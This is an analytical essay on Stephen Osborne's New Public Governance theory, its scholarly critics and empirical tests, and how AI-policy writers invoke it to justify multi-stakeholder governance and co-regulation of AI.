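# Stephen Osborne's New Public Governance and its use to justify multi-stakeholder AI governance

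## What Osborne proposed

Stephen Osborne, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, proposed New Public Governance (NPG) in 2006 as a theory of public management. He argued that governments once relied on bureaucracy, later on markets and contracts, and now make policy and provide services through networks of public and private organisations that depend on one another. Some writers on the governance of artificial intelligence now cite NPG to argue for multi-stakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, civil society and experts all help make or apply rules. A closely related arrangement is co-regulation, in which the regulated parties or other private bodies draw up some or all of the rules and a public authority approves or enforces them.

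Anyone who cites NPG to support multi-stakeholder AI governance needs separate reasons to move from the claim that governing already happens through networks to the claim that it should. Osborne himself distinguished between these two claims in 2010.

### The two regimes before NPG

Osborne spent fifteen years as a social worker and service manager before he moved to higher education in 1990, according to the University of Edinburgh Business School, where he holds the chair of International Public Management. He first set out the idea of New Public Governance in *The New Public Governance?* (Osborne, 2006), an eleven-page article that grew out of a conference address in Finland and appeared in *Public Management Review*, a journal he founded. He later expanded the article into an introductory chapter for a Routledge volume of the same title, which he edited (Osborne, 2010).

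Osborne's chapter is about "public policy implementation and public services delivery", a phrase he also uses to cover the design of policy. He divides the field's history into three regimes.

Public Administration (PA) lasted from the late nineteenth century to the late 1970s or early 1980s. Elected politicians decided policy, and a permanent bureaucracy carried it out by administering set rules. Budgets changed slightly each year, and professionals dominated the services. In Britain PA reached its height between 1945 and 1979, when people expected the welfare state to meet all their social and economic needs and uniform procedures were supposed to guarantee equal treatment. Osborne thinks this could not have lasted, because needs outgrew the public money available.

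New Public Management (NPM) followed. In its most extreme form, it rested on the belief that private-sector management techniques were better and would automatically make public services more efficient and effective. Governments broke services down into small units and tracked the cost of each. They set up arm's-length agencies, gave managers performance targets and audits, and, above all in the English-speaking countries, made providers compete for contracts. A council that had employed its own home carers under PA might, under NPM, put the work out to tender and pay the winning bidder per visit.

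By 2010 Osborne considered both regimes "partial theories, at best". Scholars of PA understood that public services are political, and they studied policymaking closely. But they tended to treat implementation as a black box, and at worst cast public managers as villains who thwart their political masters. Scholars of NPM did study implementation, looking at how managers run and change organisations. But they reduced politics to a mere "context" for management, and some even complained that democracy placed unreasonable constraints on managers. Osborne considers NPM's focus on the inner workings of single organisations its most damaging flaw, because services had come to depend on relations between many organisations.

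NPM had helped to bring this about. Dickinson's *From New Public Management to New Public Governance* explains that contracting out brought commercial and community organisations into public services alongside the state's own bodies. Because more organisations were now involved, they had to cooperate to deliver services. NPM therefore created more networks, although it had been directed partly against closed networks at the centre of government.

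Osborne therefore argued that NPM was a short, transitional stage between PA and NPG, which had been emerging since about the start of the twenty-first century. He is known for this claim, which he himself called somewhat provocative. Critics dispute that NPG is a distinct stage. Osborne concedes that the scheme is a simplification and that the regimes are "archetypes", pure types for analysis that overlap in practice. Many networks operate in the "shadow of hierarchy", meaning that a government above them could still decide alone.

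### The regime of networks

Osborne compares the three regimes on seven points:

| | Public Administration | New Public Management | New Public Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical roots | Political science and public policy | Rational or public choice theory; management studies | Institutional and network theory |
| Nature of the state | Unitary | Regulatory ("disaggregated" in the text) | Plural and pluralist |
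| Focus | The political system | The organisation | The organisation in its environment |
| Emphasis | Creating and implementing policy | Managing an organisation's resources and performance | Negotiating values, meaning and relationships |
| Resource allocation | Hierarchy | The market; classical or neo-classical contracts | Networks; relational contracts |
| Service system | Closed | Open rational | Open natural |
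| Value base | Public-sector ethos | Efficacy of competition and the marketplace | Dispersed and contested |

(In the printed table NPG's service system is "open closed", presumably a slip, since the accompanying text describes an open natural system.)

In the entries on the service system, a closed system is one where policy-making and implementation both happen inside government, in one vertical chain. An open rational system is an organisation that takes in resources from outside and turns them into services as economically as it can. In an open natural system, the surroundings matter much more. Other organisations, institutions and outside pressures both enable and limit what any one provider can do, so a good result depends on how the provider deals with them. Relational contracts, in which the parties rely on a continuing relationship instead of spelling out every duty in advance, fit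 this kind of system.

In the 2006 version of the table, which Dickinson reproduces, Osborne gave the mechanism of NPG as "trust or relational contracts". In 2010 he replaced "trust" with "networks". He also changed the value base from "neo-corporatist" to "dispersed and contested". Political scientists call a state neo-corporatist when it bargains with recognised interest groups such as employers and unions. The new value base matters for multi-stakeholder governance because it suggests parties who may not agree on what a bargain is for, whereas the earlier term suggests known parties who can strike one.

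NPG presupposes a state that is both plural and pluralist. It is plural because many interdependent actors contribute to delivering public services, and pluralist because many processes feed into policymaking.

Osborne calls a state plural when several organisations depend on one another to deliver a public service. In a town's care for elderly people, for example, the council might assess who needs help and pay for part of it, while a charity runs the day centre and a firm sends carers to people's homes. If the carers arrive late, the day centre's minibus leaves without its passengers. He calls a state pluralist when many parties influence policy. When the council decides who should qualify for free care, a ministry sets limits, an inspectorate publishes findings, the carers' association lobbies, and the charity and the firm argue from what they see every day. A state can be plural without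 being pluralist, or the reverse, since a ministry could write the rules alone and leave the care to contractors, or consult widely and deliver everything through its own staff.

Evidence that private bodies deliver public services does not show that they share in making policy, or that they should. Proposals to let companies and civic groups help write the rules for AI rely mainly on the pluralist half of Osborne's theory, which covers policy making. Most of his own examples and questions are about the plural half, which covers service delivery.

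### Five strands of public governance

"Governance" was already a crowded word when Osborne took it up. He sets aside corporate governance, which is about how an organisation directs itself and answers for its conduct, and "good" governance, the models of sound government that bodies such as the World Bank promote. What remains is public governance, in which Osborne finds five strands of research:

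- Socio-political governance covers the relationships between institutions across society as a whole. Government is no longer pre-eminent here and relies on other actors for its legitimacy and its impact.
- Public policy governance is about how policy elites and networks interact to create policy and to govern the process of making it.
- Administrative governance is an attempt to adapt PA to a state that has handed much of its work to others.
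- Contract governance deals with the contracts through which NPM operates. Osborne cites the political scientist Donald Kettl, who argued that public agencies had become responsible for systems over which they had little control.
- Network governance is about how self-organising networks of organisations provide public services, with government or without it.

Public policy governance and network governance both concern networks, but the first covers those that make policy and the second those that deliver services. In home care, for example, a body that brings ministries, firms and campaigners together to settle the rules belongs to public policy governance, while a council, a charity and a firm arranging visits belong to network governance. The same organisations may well take part in both, which is perhaps why people confuse the two.

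Osborne also places meta-governance, in which a public authority steers networks by setting their terms and direction, within public policy governance. He mentions it as a way to reassert political direction within multi-stakeholder policy networks, so even the founding text keeps a role for the state. Osborne goes beyond this literature by arguing that public governance, once an element within Public Administration (PA) and New Public Management (NPM), had become a regime in its own right.

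### What Osborne did not claim

Osborne offers NPG as a conceptual tool and as a reflection of the working lives of public managers. He writes in the introduction that the volume "is not meant to propose" NPG as a new paradigm for delivering public services, and that its aims are less normative and prescriptive than that. He put the question mark in the title on purpose. He repeats the disclaimer later in the introduction and in the conclusion, where he adds that NPG is not "the one best way" to manage public services.

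Osborne calls NPG "emergent" and "embryonic" in the introduction, but some four hundred pages later, in the conclusion, he writes that it "has become the dominant regime". This does not contradict the disclaimer, because a regime can be dominant without being desirable. But it is a large empirical claim, and a collection of theoretical chapters and case studies is limited evidence for it.

Osborne's later writings treat NPG as more than a description. *The SERVICE Framework* (Osborne, Radnor and colleagues, 2015) explicitly presents NPG as an alternative to NPM and recommends how public service organisations should run themselves. Osborne and Strokosch (2022) write in *Participation* that NPG "began as an entirely descriptive approach" and then developed into a normative theory of collaborative governance, whose supporters argue for participation as a way to make services transparent and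 responsive. They attribute the normative theory to later work by the political scientists Eva Sørensen and Jacob Torfing. That work is a better starting point than the 2010 text for anyone arguing that stakeholders should be included.

In the same paper, Osborne and Strokosch reviewed 59 articles, books and chapters (15 of them on NPG) on five movements for public service reform, to find out what had become of participation by service users. They conclude that in practice participation had stayed at the edge of service production, and that successive reforms had reinforced inequalities of power. They deliberately leave out participation in policy-making, which they regard as primarily an issue of democracy, whereas the case for participation in delivery has more to do with whether services are legitimate, transparent and effective. An argument about who should write rules needs democratic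 reasons, which evidence that users improve a service does not provide.

Osborne acknowledged inequality from the beginning. He wrote in 2010 that networks are "rarely alliances of equals" and that their members must work through differences of power before a network can be effective. A chapter of the volume by Beatriz Acevedo and Richard Common illustrates this with the British debate over how severely the law should treat cannabis, then in class C, the least serious category of illegal drugs. After lengthy meetings and consultation with stakeholders, the government's expert advisory council recommended no change. The government moved the drug up to class B anyway in early 2009 because it wanted to look tough. In this case the state was the stronger party, but where companies hold most of the knowledge and money, one would expect them to be stronger.

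Under PA, accountability follows the hierarchy. The carer answers to a manager, the manager to elected politicians, and the politicians to the voters. NPM added accountability by contract, with the outside provider answering to the public body that commissions the service. In a network, Osborne writes, accountability is "something to be negotiated" between the organisations and between the people in them. If an elderly man falls at home on a day when the firm and the charity each thought the other was visiting, nobody has clearly broken a rule. Who answers for the fall depends on what the council, the charity and the firm have agreed, and the man's family had no part in that agreement.

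Osborne describes this as a feature of networks, and he counts it among the problems that research had yet to solve.

### The questions Osborne left open

The 2010 introduction ends with seven "new questions" for researchers, and the concluding chapter discusses each one without answering it. The questions concern the proper unit of study, the organisational forms that suit a plural state, sustainability, values, the skills managers need to work with others, accountability and evaluation. Osborne considers the older questions about efficiency and performance as relevant as before.

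Osborne asks what the nature of accountability is "in fragmented plural and pluralist systems", and how anyone can hold a whole network to account for the services it delivers. Formal lines of accountability run to particular politicians, officials and contractors, but a network has no single minister or signatory who answers for all of it. He adds that accountability also depends on what a service is for and on its relationship with its users, so an answer that suits one service may not suit another.

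Osborne asks which values underpin public services when many different bodies provide them. Managers and users may want different things, so he also asks how to govern the contradictions between them and how such conflict affects the service. Even the words "client", "customer" and "citizen" imply different ideas of what a provider owes the people it serves. Osborne quotes the social scientist Paul Hoggett, who argues that public organisations have contradictory tasks and that it is even important for some of them to fail, because the public has not made up its mind.

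These gaps matter to anyone who uses the theory to design a multi-stakeholder body, because the designer must decide who answers for the body's decisions and whose values prevail when members disagree. The 2010 text describes both problems carefully but doesn't solve them.

### From networks to services

When Osborne later gave his own answer, he moved away from networks. In *A New Theory for Public Service Management?*, Osborne, Radnor and Nasi (2013) argue that existing theory has two "fatal flaws". The first, a familiar complaint about NPM, is that theorists look inside single organisations when delivery happens between them. The second, which is new, is that public management borrowed its ideas from manufacturing, although public services are not manufactured goods. They instead propose a "public service-dominant" approach, which draws on business research about services.

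Goods are produced before they are used, but services are produced and used at the same time. A firm that makes chairs can therefore cut its production costs without the buyer noticing. Osborne and colleagues contrast this with a residential home that saves money by employing fewer or less well-trained staff, which directly worsens the residents' care and may eventually threaten the home's survival. Users also help produce the service, as a pupil does by working at a lesson. Osborne and colleagues therefore regard this contribution, which they call co-production, as part of every service, whether or not anyone planned for it, and see the practical task as using it well.

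Bocconi University, where Greta Nasi teaches, summarises the 2013 article as having consequences for four areas of management: strategic orientation, marketing, co-production and operations management. Marketing here means turning a public body's intentions into a specific promise that users can understand and trust. On this view, efficient operations alone will make services cheaper to run but no more effective.

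In an earlier conference version, *A new theory for public services management?*, Osborne, Radnor and Nasi (2012) kept the older concerns with administration and management within the new framework. NPG remained, but its meaning changed. By 2015 Osborne and colleagues were calling the view of services as products of inter-organisational networks "necessary but not sufficient". They now focused on the whole service system, which includes users, their families, local communities and technology as well as the organisations. This later theory centres on the person who receives a service, who is a rather different kind of participant from a company that negotiates the rules for its own products. In *From public service-dominant logic to public service logic*, Osborne (2018) shortened the name of the approach and asked in the subtitle whether public service organisations are capable of co-production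 at all.

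## Criticism of the paradigm and research that tests it

Osborne's 2010 book, which launched NPG, also contained some of the earliest criticism of it. It included chapters by scholars who doubted that "governance" meant anything new, that anyone had shown that a new regime existed, or that networks could function without a government directing them. Later researchers have tested parts of the theory against evidence.

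### Whether "governance" names anything

Owen Hughes of Monash University begins his chapter, *Does Governance Exist?*, with the dictionary meaning of "governance", which for centuries has been steering or running something. People use the word for golf clubs as well as states. In 1996 the political scientist R. A. W. Rhodes listed six separate uses of the word and proposed to keep only one, self-organising networks of organisations. Hughes replies that several of the six are just the ordinary word with an adjective in front, as in "corporate governance". Rhodes's proposal would also leave us unable to talk about the governance of a school. And if governance means networks by definition, nobody can test the claim that governance has become networked.

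Hughes's argument about power is more damaging. A tax office that once made its decisions in private may now ask accountants and taxpayers for their views, because its work is harder without public support, but its legal powers haven't changed. Hughes sees "no concession of power" in this, only a government that uses the same power more judiciously. Consultations and advisory groups are therefore weak evidence that government shares decisions with outsiders. Showing that it does would require cases where outsiders blocked or changed something the agency wanted.

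Osborne admits in a note that scholars of public services tend to greet every change as the "New Something-or-other", and says he did the same with "New Public Governance" mainly to distinguish his idea from other theories of governance. Hughes calls NPG "diffuse and ill-defined" but thinks it may offer a way forward, as long as it does not become a programme that nobody can specify, which is how he thinks NPM failed.

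The argument about power does not refute Osborne's definition either, because his pluralist state requires only that many processes "inform" policy-making. A tax office that consults accountants but still decides alone meets that condition. The definition therefore offers little support to someone who wants companies and civic groups to share in decisions.

### Whether a new regime has arrived

In *What Endures?*, Laurence Lynn of the University of Chicago compares the "new governance" with the "new administration" that the American scholar John Gaus proclaimed in the early 1920s. By the mid-1930s, scholars had dropped the word "new" and spoke of public administration. They could point to a professional civil service, an income tax and the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921, and almost nobody denied that a modern administrative state was emerging.

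Lynn asks whether the case for the new governance is as good. He says a convincing argument needs a claim, reasons, evidence, a statement of its limits and a "warrant", a principle that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Reformers gave much the same reasons both times, arguing that society had become too complex for the old institutions. But advocates of the new governance often rely on hand-picked examples of what may be coming and mix what is happening with what they would like to happen. Lynn judges the evidence "as yet unconvincing".

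Lynn acknowledges that the earlier reformers could not prove everything they claimed. Leonard White, one of their leading scholars, admitted in 1933 that nobody had adequate proof that the new institutions worked better. Lynn also credits supporters of the new governance with some real data, such as figures on the growing role of non-profit organisations in publicly financed services. However, those figures cover who delivers services, not who makes policy.

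Lynn finds that most writers justify the new governance by appealing to a vague notion of globalisation, so he builds a better argument for them. Elected bodies have always struggled to control their bureaucracies, and expert officials develop interests of their own, so citizens and politicians might prefer to hand some of the state's work to civil society. Lynn doubts that they will. Legislatures, courts and constitutions remain in place, and when people question how officials use delegated power, politicians come under pressure to restore familiar forms of accountability. He thought the response to the 2008 financial crisis had settled the point. Even so, he gave the new governance a "reasonable but uncertain prospect" of becoming as established as public administration had.

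Cataldi (2024), in *New Public Governance as a Hybrid*, rejects what she calls the "linear substitution" hypothesis, that NPG replaces NPM. She argues that reformers kept key elements of NPM and laid NPG on top of them, and that NPG will probably merge into NPM over time.

Osborne had already conceded that the regimes overlap, so the dispute is about which one is prevailing. Osborne thought NPG was, whereas Cataldi sets out to explain why NPM has persisted and remains dominant. Suppose a council, a charity and a care firm meet every month to sort out problems with home visits, while the council still pays the firm per visit and publishes a count of its late arrivals. If Osborne is right, the meeting should come to matter more than the contract, whereas if Cataldi is right, the contract will survive and the meeting will become another way of managing it.

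In 2006, the same year as Osborne's first article, Patrick Dunleavy, Helen Margetts and two colleagues declared NPM dead and proposed a rival successor, digital-era governance. As Hughes summarises their theory, governments put back together what NPM had split into separate units, organise services around users' needs, and deliver those services electronically. A widow might report her husband's death once, for example, and every department would update its records. This requires shared databases and common standards, which a central authority is well placed to impose. Osborne and Dunleavy's group agree that NPM fragmented the state, but Osborne looks to relationships between organisations to coordinate the separate parts, while Dunleavy's group expects governments to reunite them.

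### Governing the networks

Guy Peters of the University of Pittsburgh accepts that networks have taken on some of the work of governing, but in *Meta-governance and Public Management* he observes that parliaments and bureaucracies, for all their faults, have rules that let them reach a decision, and networks usually don't. Network members bargain towards consensus, and may end up with no agreement or with whatever the least willing member will accept.

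Peters argues that networks may not be much more inclusive than elections. A group needs some organisation to take part and some skill in persuasion to get its way, and the people whom representative politics neglects tend to have little of either. Peters relies mostly on general reasoning and concedes that the problems may not be self-evident.

Peters thinks governments almost certainly can't go back to the old hierarchy, because people who have gained a say would be reluctant to lose it. Governments can instead practise meta-governance, in which the public authority sets goals, measures results and leaves the network to choose its methods. The authority can still control one or two basic inputs, such as the budget or staff numbers, and can use guidelines without legal force (soft law). It can also try to spread a sense of the public interest among the network's members, which Peters considers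 one of the cheapest and most effective methods, at least until a new government arrives with different values.

In the home-care example, the council could set a maximum waiting time and a total budget, then let the charity and the firm plan the visits. If they failed, it could take the work back. Peters notes that this threat is much weaker in international affairs, where soft law may be the only tool available. A multi-stakeholder body working across borders therefore lacks the fallback that makes meta-governance credible within a country.

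Osborne can accept all this, since he counts meta-governance as part of public governance. But the result is a mixture, which Cataldi's word "hybrid" describes rather well. The power to take the work back comes from PA, the performance measures come from NPM, and only the bargaining among members is distinctive of NPG. When such a network does good work, some of the credit may therefore belong to the authority above it.

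### Whom a citizen can hold responsible

The most serious objection to NPG concerns accountability. Suppose a council decides who qualifies for free home care. A widow it refuses can complain to her councillor, and if enough voters agree with her, they can vote the councillors out. This works, though imperfectly, because the council is responsible for the decision.

Now suppose the council hands the decision to a board on which it has one seat, alongside the care firm, the charity and a carers' association. The board agrees on a compromise and the widow again gets nothing. The council tells her it wanted a more generous rule, the firm says it only accepted the charity's wording, and the charity says it took the best deal on offer, and all three may be telling the truth.

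Voters can replace their councillors, but the new councillors will still hold only one seat in four. The firm answers to its owners and the charity to its trustees, and the widow has no say in choosing either group. Even if the members negotiate who is accountable for what, as Osborne says networks do, the widow cannot enforce their agreement, and each member has a reason to prefer terms that minimize its own blame.

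Peters adds that accountability is also how governments learn. When the link between politicians and a programme weakens, it becomes harder both to punish anyone for the programme's mistakes and to correct them. Lynn raises a political objection, asking why citizens of a representative democracy would swap accountability they understand for something more diffuse and ambiguous.

A defender of NPG can reply that the comparison overstates how well elected bodies controlled officials under the old system. Lynn himself quotes the political scientist Fred Riggs, who wrote that representative bodies had never found it easy to control their bureaucracies, even in the most democratic countries. The widow's councillor may never have read the rule that an official applied to her case. This is a fair reason to think NPG gives up less than the comparison suggests, but it doesn't show that a network would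 do better.

A more promising reply is to have the board only draft the rule and require the council to approve it, so that the widow knows whom to blame. Co-regulation works this way, so the objection applies less to it than to bodies whose members decide jointly. How well this answers the objection depends largely on whether the council could realistically refuse. If the council knows far less about care than the firm does, it may approve whatever the board sends, and the widow would have little chance of getting a different rule even though she knows who is responsible.

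### Evidence on whether networks have taken over

*A shift in paradigm?* (Hammerschmid, Palaric and colleagues, 2023) is the best comparative test of the claim that networks now dominate. It examines how eight European governments (Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and the United Kingdom) planned to digitalise public services. Many scholars had assumed that digital technology favours networks, so any shift seemed likely to be visible in these plans.

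For each country, the researchers took an early national strategy, mostly from the late 1990s or early 2000s, and a recent one from between 2014 and 2018. Coders read the 16 documents in the original languages and labelled sentences by theme, such as the goals of government or the actors in charge, applying 5,649 labels across 27 categories. Because the documents differed greatly in length, the researchers calculated each category's share of the labels within its theme, then averaged the shares across countries. If networks were becoming dominant, the newer strategies should give outside organisations and junior officials a larger role in steering and refer more often to work with partners outside the state.

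| Share of labels within each theme | Early strategies | Recent strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Central steering | 76.4% | 79.3% |
| Decentralised steering | 23.6% | 20.7% |
| Middle managers and lower officials as steering actors | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Specialised agencies as steering actors | 16.7% | 15.5% |
| Collaboration within the public sector | 79.3% | 67.2% |

Organisations outside the state had no steering role in any country. Ministries and political leaders accounted for about 60 per cent of the references to steering actors in the recent strategies. Governments' most frequent goals were user-friendly services and efficiency, both typical of NPM. Specialised agencies, also typical of NPM, had barely declined. Their persistence is somewhat at odds with Dunleavy's claim that NPM was dead, although the strong central coordination fits digital-era governance well.

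Some of the changes were ones NPG would predict, although governments did not give their partners control. References to collaboration with companies and with civil society each rose by about six percentage points, and the recent Dutch strategy gave collaboration outside the public sector as much attention as collaboration within it.

Hammerschmid and colleagues describe their results as a reassertion of the centre, but the rise in central steering was under three points and not statistically significant. The figures support the weaker conclusion that the centre never lost its lead. With only eight documents in each group, the tests could easily miss a modest change in either direction.

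The evidence is also biased toward central governments, which issued these strategies and are likely to write about themselves. The researchers acknowledge this bias and accept that networks might still dominate the day-to-day delivery of services, which is Osborne's main interest. Plans for one field of policy cannot support their conclusion that networked governance is an "academic invention" and not a model of reality. The study is still evidence against the claim that European governments have in fact adopted NPG as their way of making digital policy.

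Two members of the team, Rackwitz and Palaric, looked more closely at France and Germany. *A shift towards collaboration?* found that the language of networks had become more influential in both countries' strategies, but that this was not connected to a greater role for non-state actors in actual decisions. Hughes had warned against mistaking involvement for power, and in these two countries talk of involvement was also a poor guide to who took part in decisions.

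### Evidence on whether participation improves results

Whether wide participation leads to better decisions is a separate question from whether networks are common. Environmental policy offers the largest body of evidence, because governments have experimented with participation there for decades and scholars have written up hundreds of cases. A research group based mainly at Leuphana University in Germany set out to turn these case studies into comparable data.

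Jager, Challies and colleagues describe the method in a conference paper on the first 250 cases. Three people independently read each published case study and scored it on 315 variables. At that stage, the group found that who took part mattered more than including as many people as possible.

The finished analysis, published in 2023, covered 305 public decisions in 22 Western democracies. The group measured how intensively participants and organisers communicated, how far participants could shape the decision, and how fully they represented the interests at stake. It then used regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, to see which of these were associated with stronger environmental provisions in the resulting plans, agreements and permits.

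All three did, and the most consistent predictor was the power participants had over the decision. This suggests that consulting people achieves less than giving them a share in the decision. Intensive communication was associated with stronger measures for nature conservation, but it had no detectable association with measures protecting people's health from environmental harm.

Authorities that favor environmental protection may both invite more participation and adopt stricter rules, which could explain the correlation between the two. In an earlier round of the analysis, most of the correlation disappeared once the researchers controlled for the authority's own goals, but in the finished version it remained after that adjustment. This change makes the result good evidence but not conclusive, especially as scholars chose which cases to write about and nobody assigned participation at random.

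The researchers scored what a plan or permit promised. A high score therefore does not mean that a river became cleaner, that the process was fair, or that a citizen who disliked the result had anyone to hold to account.

The findings give NPG limited support. They concern policymaking and suggest that sharing power can improve decisions. But most of the cases were particular decisions led by a government agency, which is much closer to Peters's steered networks than to a society that governs itself. The participants' own attitudes to the environment also strongly predicted the result, so a process dominated by people who want weak rules may well produce them. This is a concern wherever regulated companies have most of the seats.

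Challies, Newig and colleagues compared the proposals that participants had agreed on with the authorities' binding decisions in 307 cases from the same project. The decisions tended to be slightly less favourable to the environment. Citizens know whom to hold responsible when a public authority makes the final decision, but in these cases that arrangement also went with somewhat weaker environmental protection.

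## How writers on AI use the idea

Few writers on AI policy build on Osborne. A short search found only one article that bases a proposal for governing AI on his 2010 book. Ismael Peña-López of the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya has applied New Public Governance to public administration and has written separately about how governments should buy AI. Others recommend sharing the work of governance for reasons that do not come from Osborne.

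### Public institutions as co-designers

The one article, *What role(s) for Public Institutions in Emerging AI Ecosystems?* by Varone, Ceschel and colleagues, appeared in an Italian management journal in May 2025. It combines NPG with the "triple helix", a model that explains innovation by the interaction of universities, industry and government. Varone and colleagues developed their proposal within the Rome Technopole, a project that helps move academic research into industrial use.

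Varone and colleagues argue that governments now both write rules for AI, such as the EU's AI Act, and supervise it, as Italy did when it temporarily stopped ChatGPT from processing users' data. They think both come too late. Legislation moves more slowly than the technology, which they call "governance lag", and authorities often step in only after someone has been harmed. They add that public bodies that only make and enforce rules miss the design stage, when it is easier to build in ethical standards. Their account is somewhat out of date. They call the AI Act "proposed", though it had become law in 2024, and they don't mention the code of practice that experts were then drafting under it with companies and civic groups taking part.

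They want public institutions to take on three further roles:

- As co-designers, officials would set goals together with developers and researchers, sit on the steering committees of projects and join in pilots.
- As coordinators, they would turn broad legal aims such as fairness into practical guidance, set common standards and organise audits.
- As promoters of technology transfer, they would pay for pilots, run test beds and introduce researchers to firms. They would also offer training, subsidies and open data to organisations outside the design process.

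Suppose a firm is building software to plan home carers' visits. At present a care ministry would wait for the product, check it against the law and complain if it failed. Under this proposal an official would work with the firm and a university team from the start, and could insist that the software never leave a frail person unvisited for two days. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, because the firm can add that requirement cheaply at the beginning, but perhaps not once a hundred councils are using the product.

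Varone and colleagues' proposal for multi-stakeholder AI governance would change little without its references to Osborne. They retell his history of the three regimes and then write that under NPG public institutions are "not merely rule-setting bodies, but co-designers". Osborne described a regime and said he was not prescribing one, so the new role is their own addition. Their point about governance lag and their claim that public involvement would reduce the "democratic deficit" of an industry-driven technology both come from research on AI governance.

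It is also narrower than multi-stakeholder governance. The triple helix does not include civil society, and Varone and colleagues list non-profits, local governments and community groups mainly among the recipients outside the core design process. In the care example, the charity and the council would get the finished software and some training. The ministry would be expected to represent the people who receive care, much as it would have under PA.

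Varone and colleagues acknowledge two obstacles. Firms may want to release products quickly while public institutions want safeguards, so they suggest contracts with milestones, regular check-ins and oversight committees that make funding and approval depend on ethical standards. Partners may also lose trust in agencies that impose rules without explaining them, so they suggest roundtables, live-streamed discussions and published reasons for major decisions. They add that these are only two of many possible frictions and describe the framework as "purely conceptual".

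The answer to the first obstacle is a form of meta-governance, because it works only if a public authority can withhold money or approval. But a ministry that has helped to design a product, paid for its trials and promoted it to councils has reasons to overlook its faults, so a government that adopted the proposal would probably have to give supervision to a separate body.

### NPG as a toolbox

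Peña-López's *New Public Governance in practice* (2025) relies on Osborne much more heavily, but its subject is public administration in general. It turns the theory into a set of instruments for reform, grouped under six headings that range from governance and talent to democratic quality. It presents many entries from Osborne's comparison of the regimes as features of the administration that reformers should build.

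Some of Osborne's ideas do not work as guidance for reform. His statement that values are "dispersed and contested" describes a condition that managers have to cope with, and a reformer cannot do much with it as an instruction. Peña-López also repeats a probable misprint from Osborne's table, reporting that the service system has an "open-closed nature". Peña-López reproduces another table, by Krogh and Triantafillou, that compares how three models of reform treat outsiders and how they organise government internally. The cell for NPG's internal organisation contains only a question mark, and the toolbox is an attempt to fill that gap.

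*Meaningful Stakeholder Engagement in Public Procurement for Artificial Intelligence* (Peña-López, 2025) draws on existing literature and ten expert interviews to advise governments on buying AI. Peña-López argues that an AI system inside a public administration is infrastructure, because it reorganises how officials work and affects services well beyond the original purchase, and that governments should therefore involve many different parties from defining the problem to evaluating the results. Peña-López finds that official strategies often mention engagement, but agencies tend to improvise it or stop at consultation that has no real influence on decisions.

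This advice follows the framework of mission-oriented policy, in which a government sets a goal for society and organises public and private efforts around it. The playbook's published bibliography, *Public procurement strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, includes Peña-López's paper on NPG, so the playbook is at least indirectly connected to Osborne. The title of a piece that Peña-López posted in April 2025 places AI within the NPG paradigm.

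### Similar conclusions from other theories

*The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (Albous, Alboloushi and Lacheret, 2025) compares how Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have adopted AI in government. One of its measures of success is collaborative governance, but it takes its theory from the political economist Elinor Ostrom rather than from NPG. Ostrom's framework distinguishes rules about who may decide, rules about how they decide, and rules for daily operations. The paper mentions NPG only in passing, as a label for mixtures of NPM with later ideas. The Osborne it cites is David Osborne, co-author of *Reinventing Government*, a book that promoted market-style reform.

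Albous and colleagues studied 62 public documents and interviewed 39 people, mostly officials and experts. Their findings are a problem for anyone who wants to fix governance lag by adding participants. The UAE had turned many AI pilots into working services, while Kuwait, with comparable wealth, had mostly not got beyond pilots. In Kuwait, several public bodies could each block a project. One senior official described getting approval to use a dataset as "three signatures, three calendars", and an agreement signed with Google in January 2023 was still waiting for clearance. Yet Kuwait's national AI strategy put relatively more emphasis on collaborative governance than the UAE's did.

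In the UAE, authority was concentrated, and collaboration had a good deal of hierarchy behind it. The researchers' main example of collaboration is DubaiNow, an app that combines more than 280 services from 44 public and private bodies. Agencies that are slow to connect to it can be fined.

The study doesn't directly test multi-stakeholder rule-making, because it concerns governments' use of AI and parts of the state held the vetoes in Kuwait. Some of the UAE's results also come from the agencies' own figures. Albous and colleagues worry that the UAE leaves too little room for challenge. They recommend an independent audit office and a public register of high-risk systems, with 30 days for comment before a new system goes into use. For Kuwait, they recommend a single coordinator who can settle disputes, and they warn against adding more veto points.

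Other writers start from theories of regulation. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) draws on "smart regulation", the idea that trading partners, commercial institutions, international organisations and civic groups can all help to control a company's behaviour. This also spreads governance beyond the state, but it adds overseers of the company, whereas the kind of partnership Varone and colleagues propose would give the company a share in decisions. Roxana Radu's 2021 study of national AI strategies described a hybrid form of governance that mixed public and private roles. It is now useful mainly as a record of the first strategies.

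*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, an unsigned chapter in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, makes the fullest democratic argument. It argues that everyone should have a part in governing AI because AI will affect everyone. It takes three conditions for co-governance from the political scientist Julien Talpin: citizens must hold part of the authority to decide, have some power over the agenda, and meet regularly over months or years.

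The chapter does not cite Osborne, but two of its footnotes cite related work. One cites a contribution to a 2012 book with "New Public Governance" in its title, and the other cites an article on public service logic, Osborne's later theory, in the journal he founded. Both footnotes support claims about the benefits of participation, such as the value people get from feeling heard. The main argument rests on democratic values, and it would be wrong to credit Osborne with it.

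The best example in the chapter is Porto Alegre in Brazil, where citizens decided how to spend more than a tenth of the city's budget. Over 14,000 people took part each year, the local legislature approved their choices, and the groups then monitored the work. Corruption reportedly fell. The American examples from AI policy are much weaker. In 2024 a federal agency asked for comments on openly available AI models, received 332, and based its report largely on them. The agency consulted citizens but gave them no authority to decide, so this example fails the first of the three conditions.

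### The missing premise

Together, these writings suggest that governments should make AI rules jointly with the people who know most about the technology, since those people work outside government and governing already happens through networks.

The first step is doubtful for digital policy, because outside organisations did little of the steering in the European strategies that Hammerschmid and colleagues examined. The second step is much better supported. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, industry developed nearly 90 per cent of the world's most notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 per cent a year earlier. Only a few firms can build the most advanced systems, so they make many of the decisions that determine the risks.

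Even if both steps are true, needing someone's knowledge doesn't by itself justify sharing authority with them. That conclusion also requires a claim about what governments ought to do. A government that lacks knowledge can compel companies to hand over their test results, hire engineers, pay independent laboratories or ask for comments. Hughes's tax office learns from accountants without sharing its powers with them.

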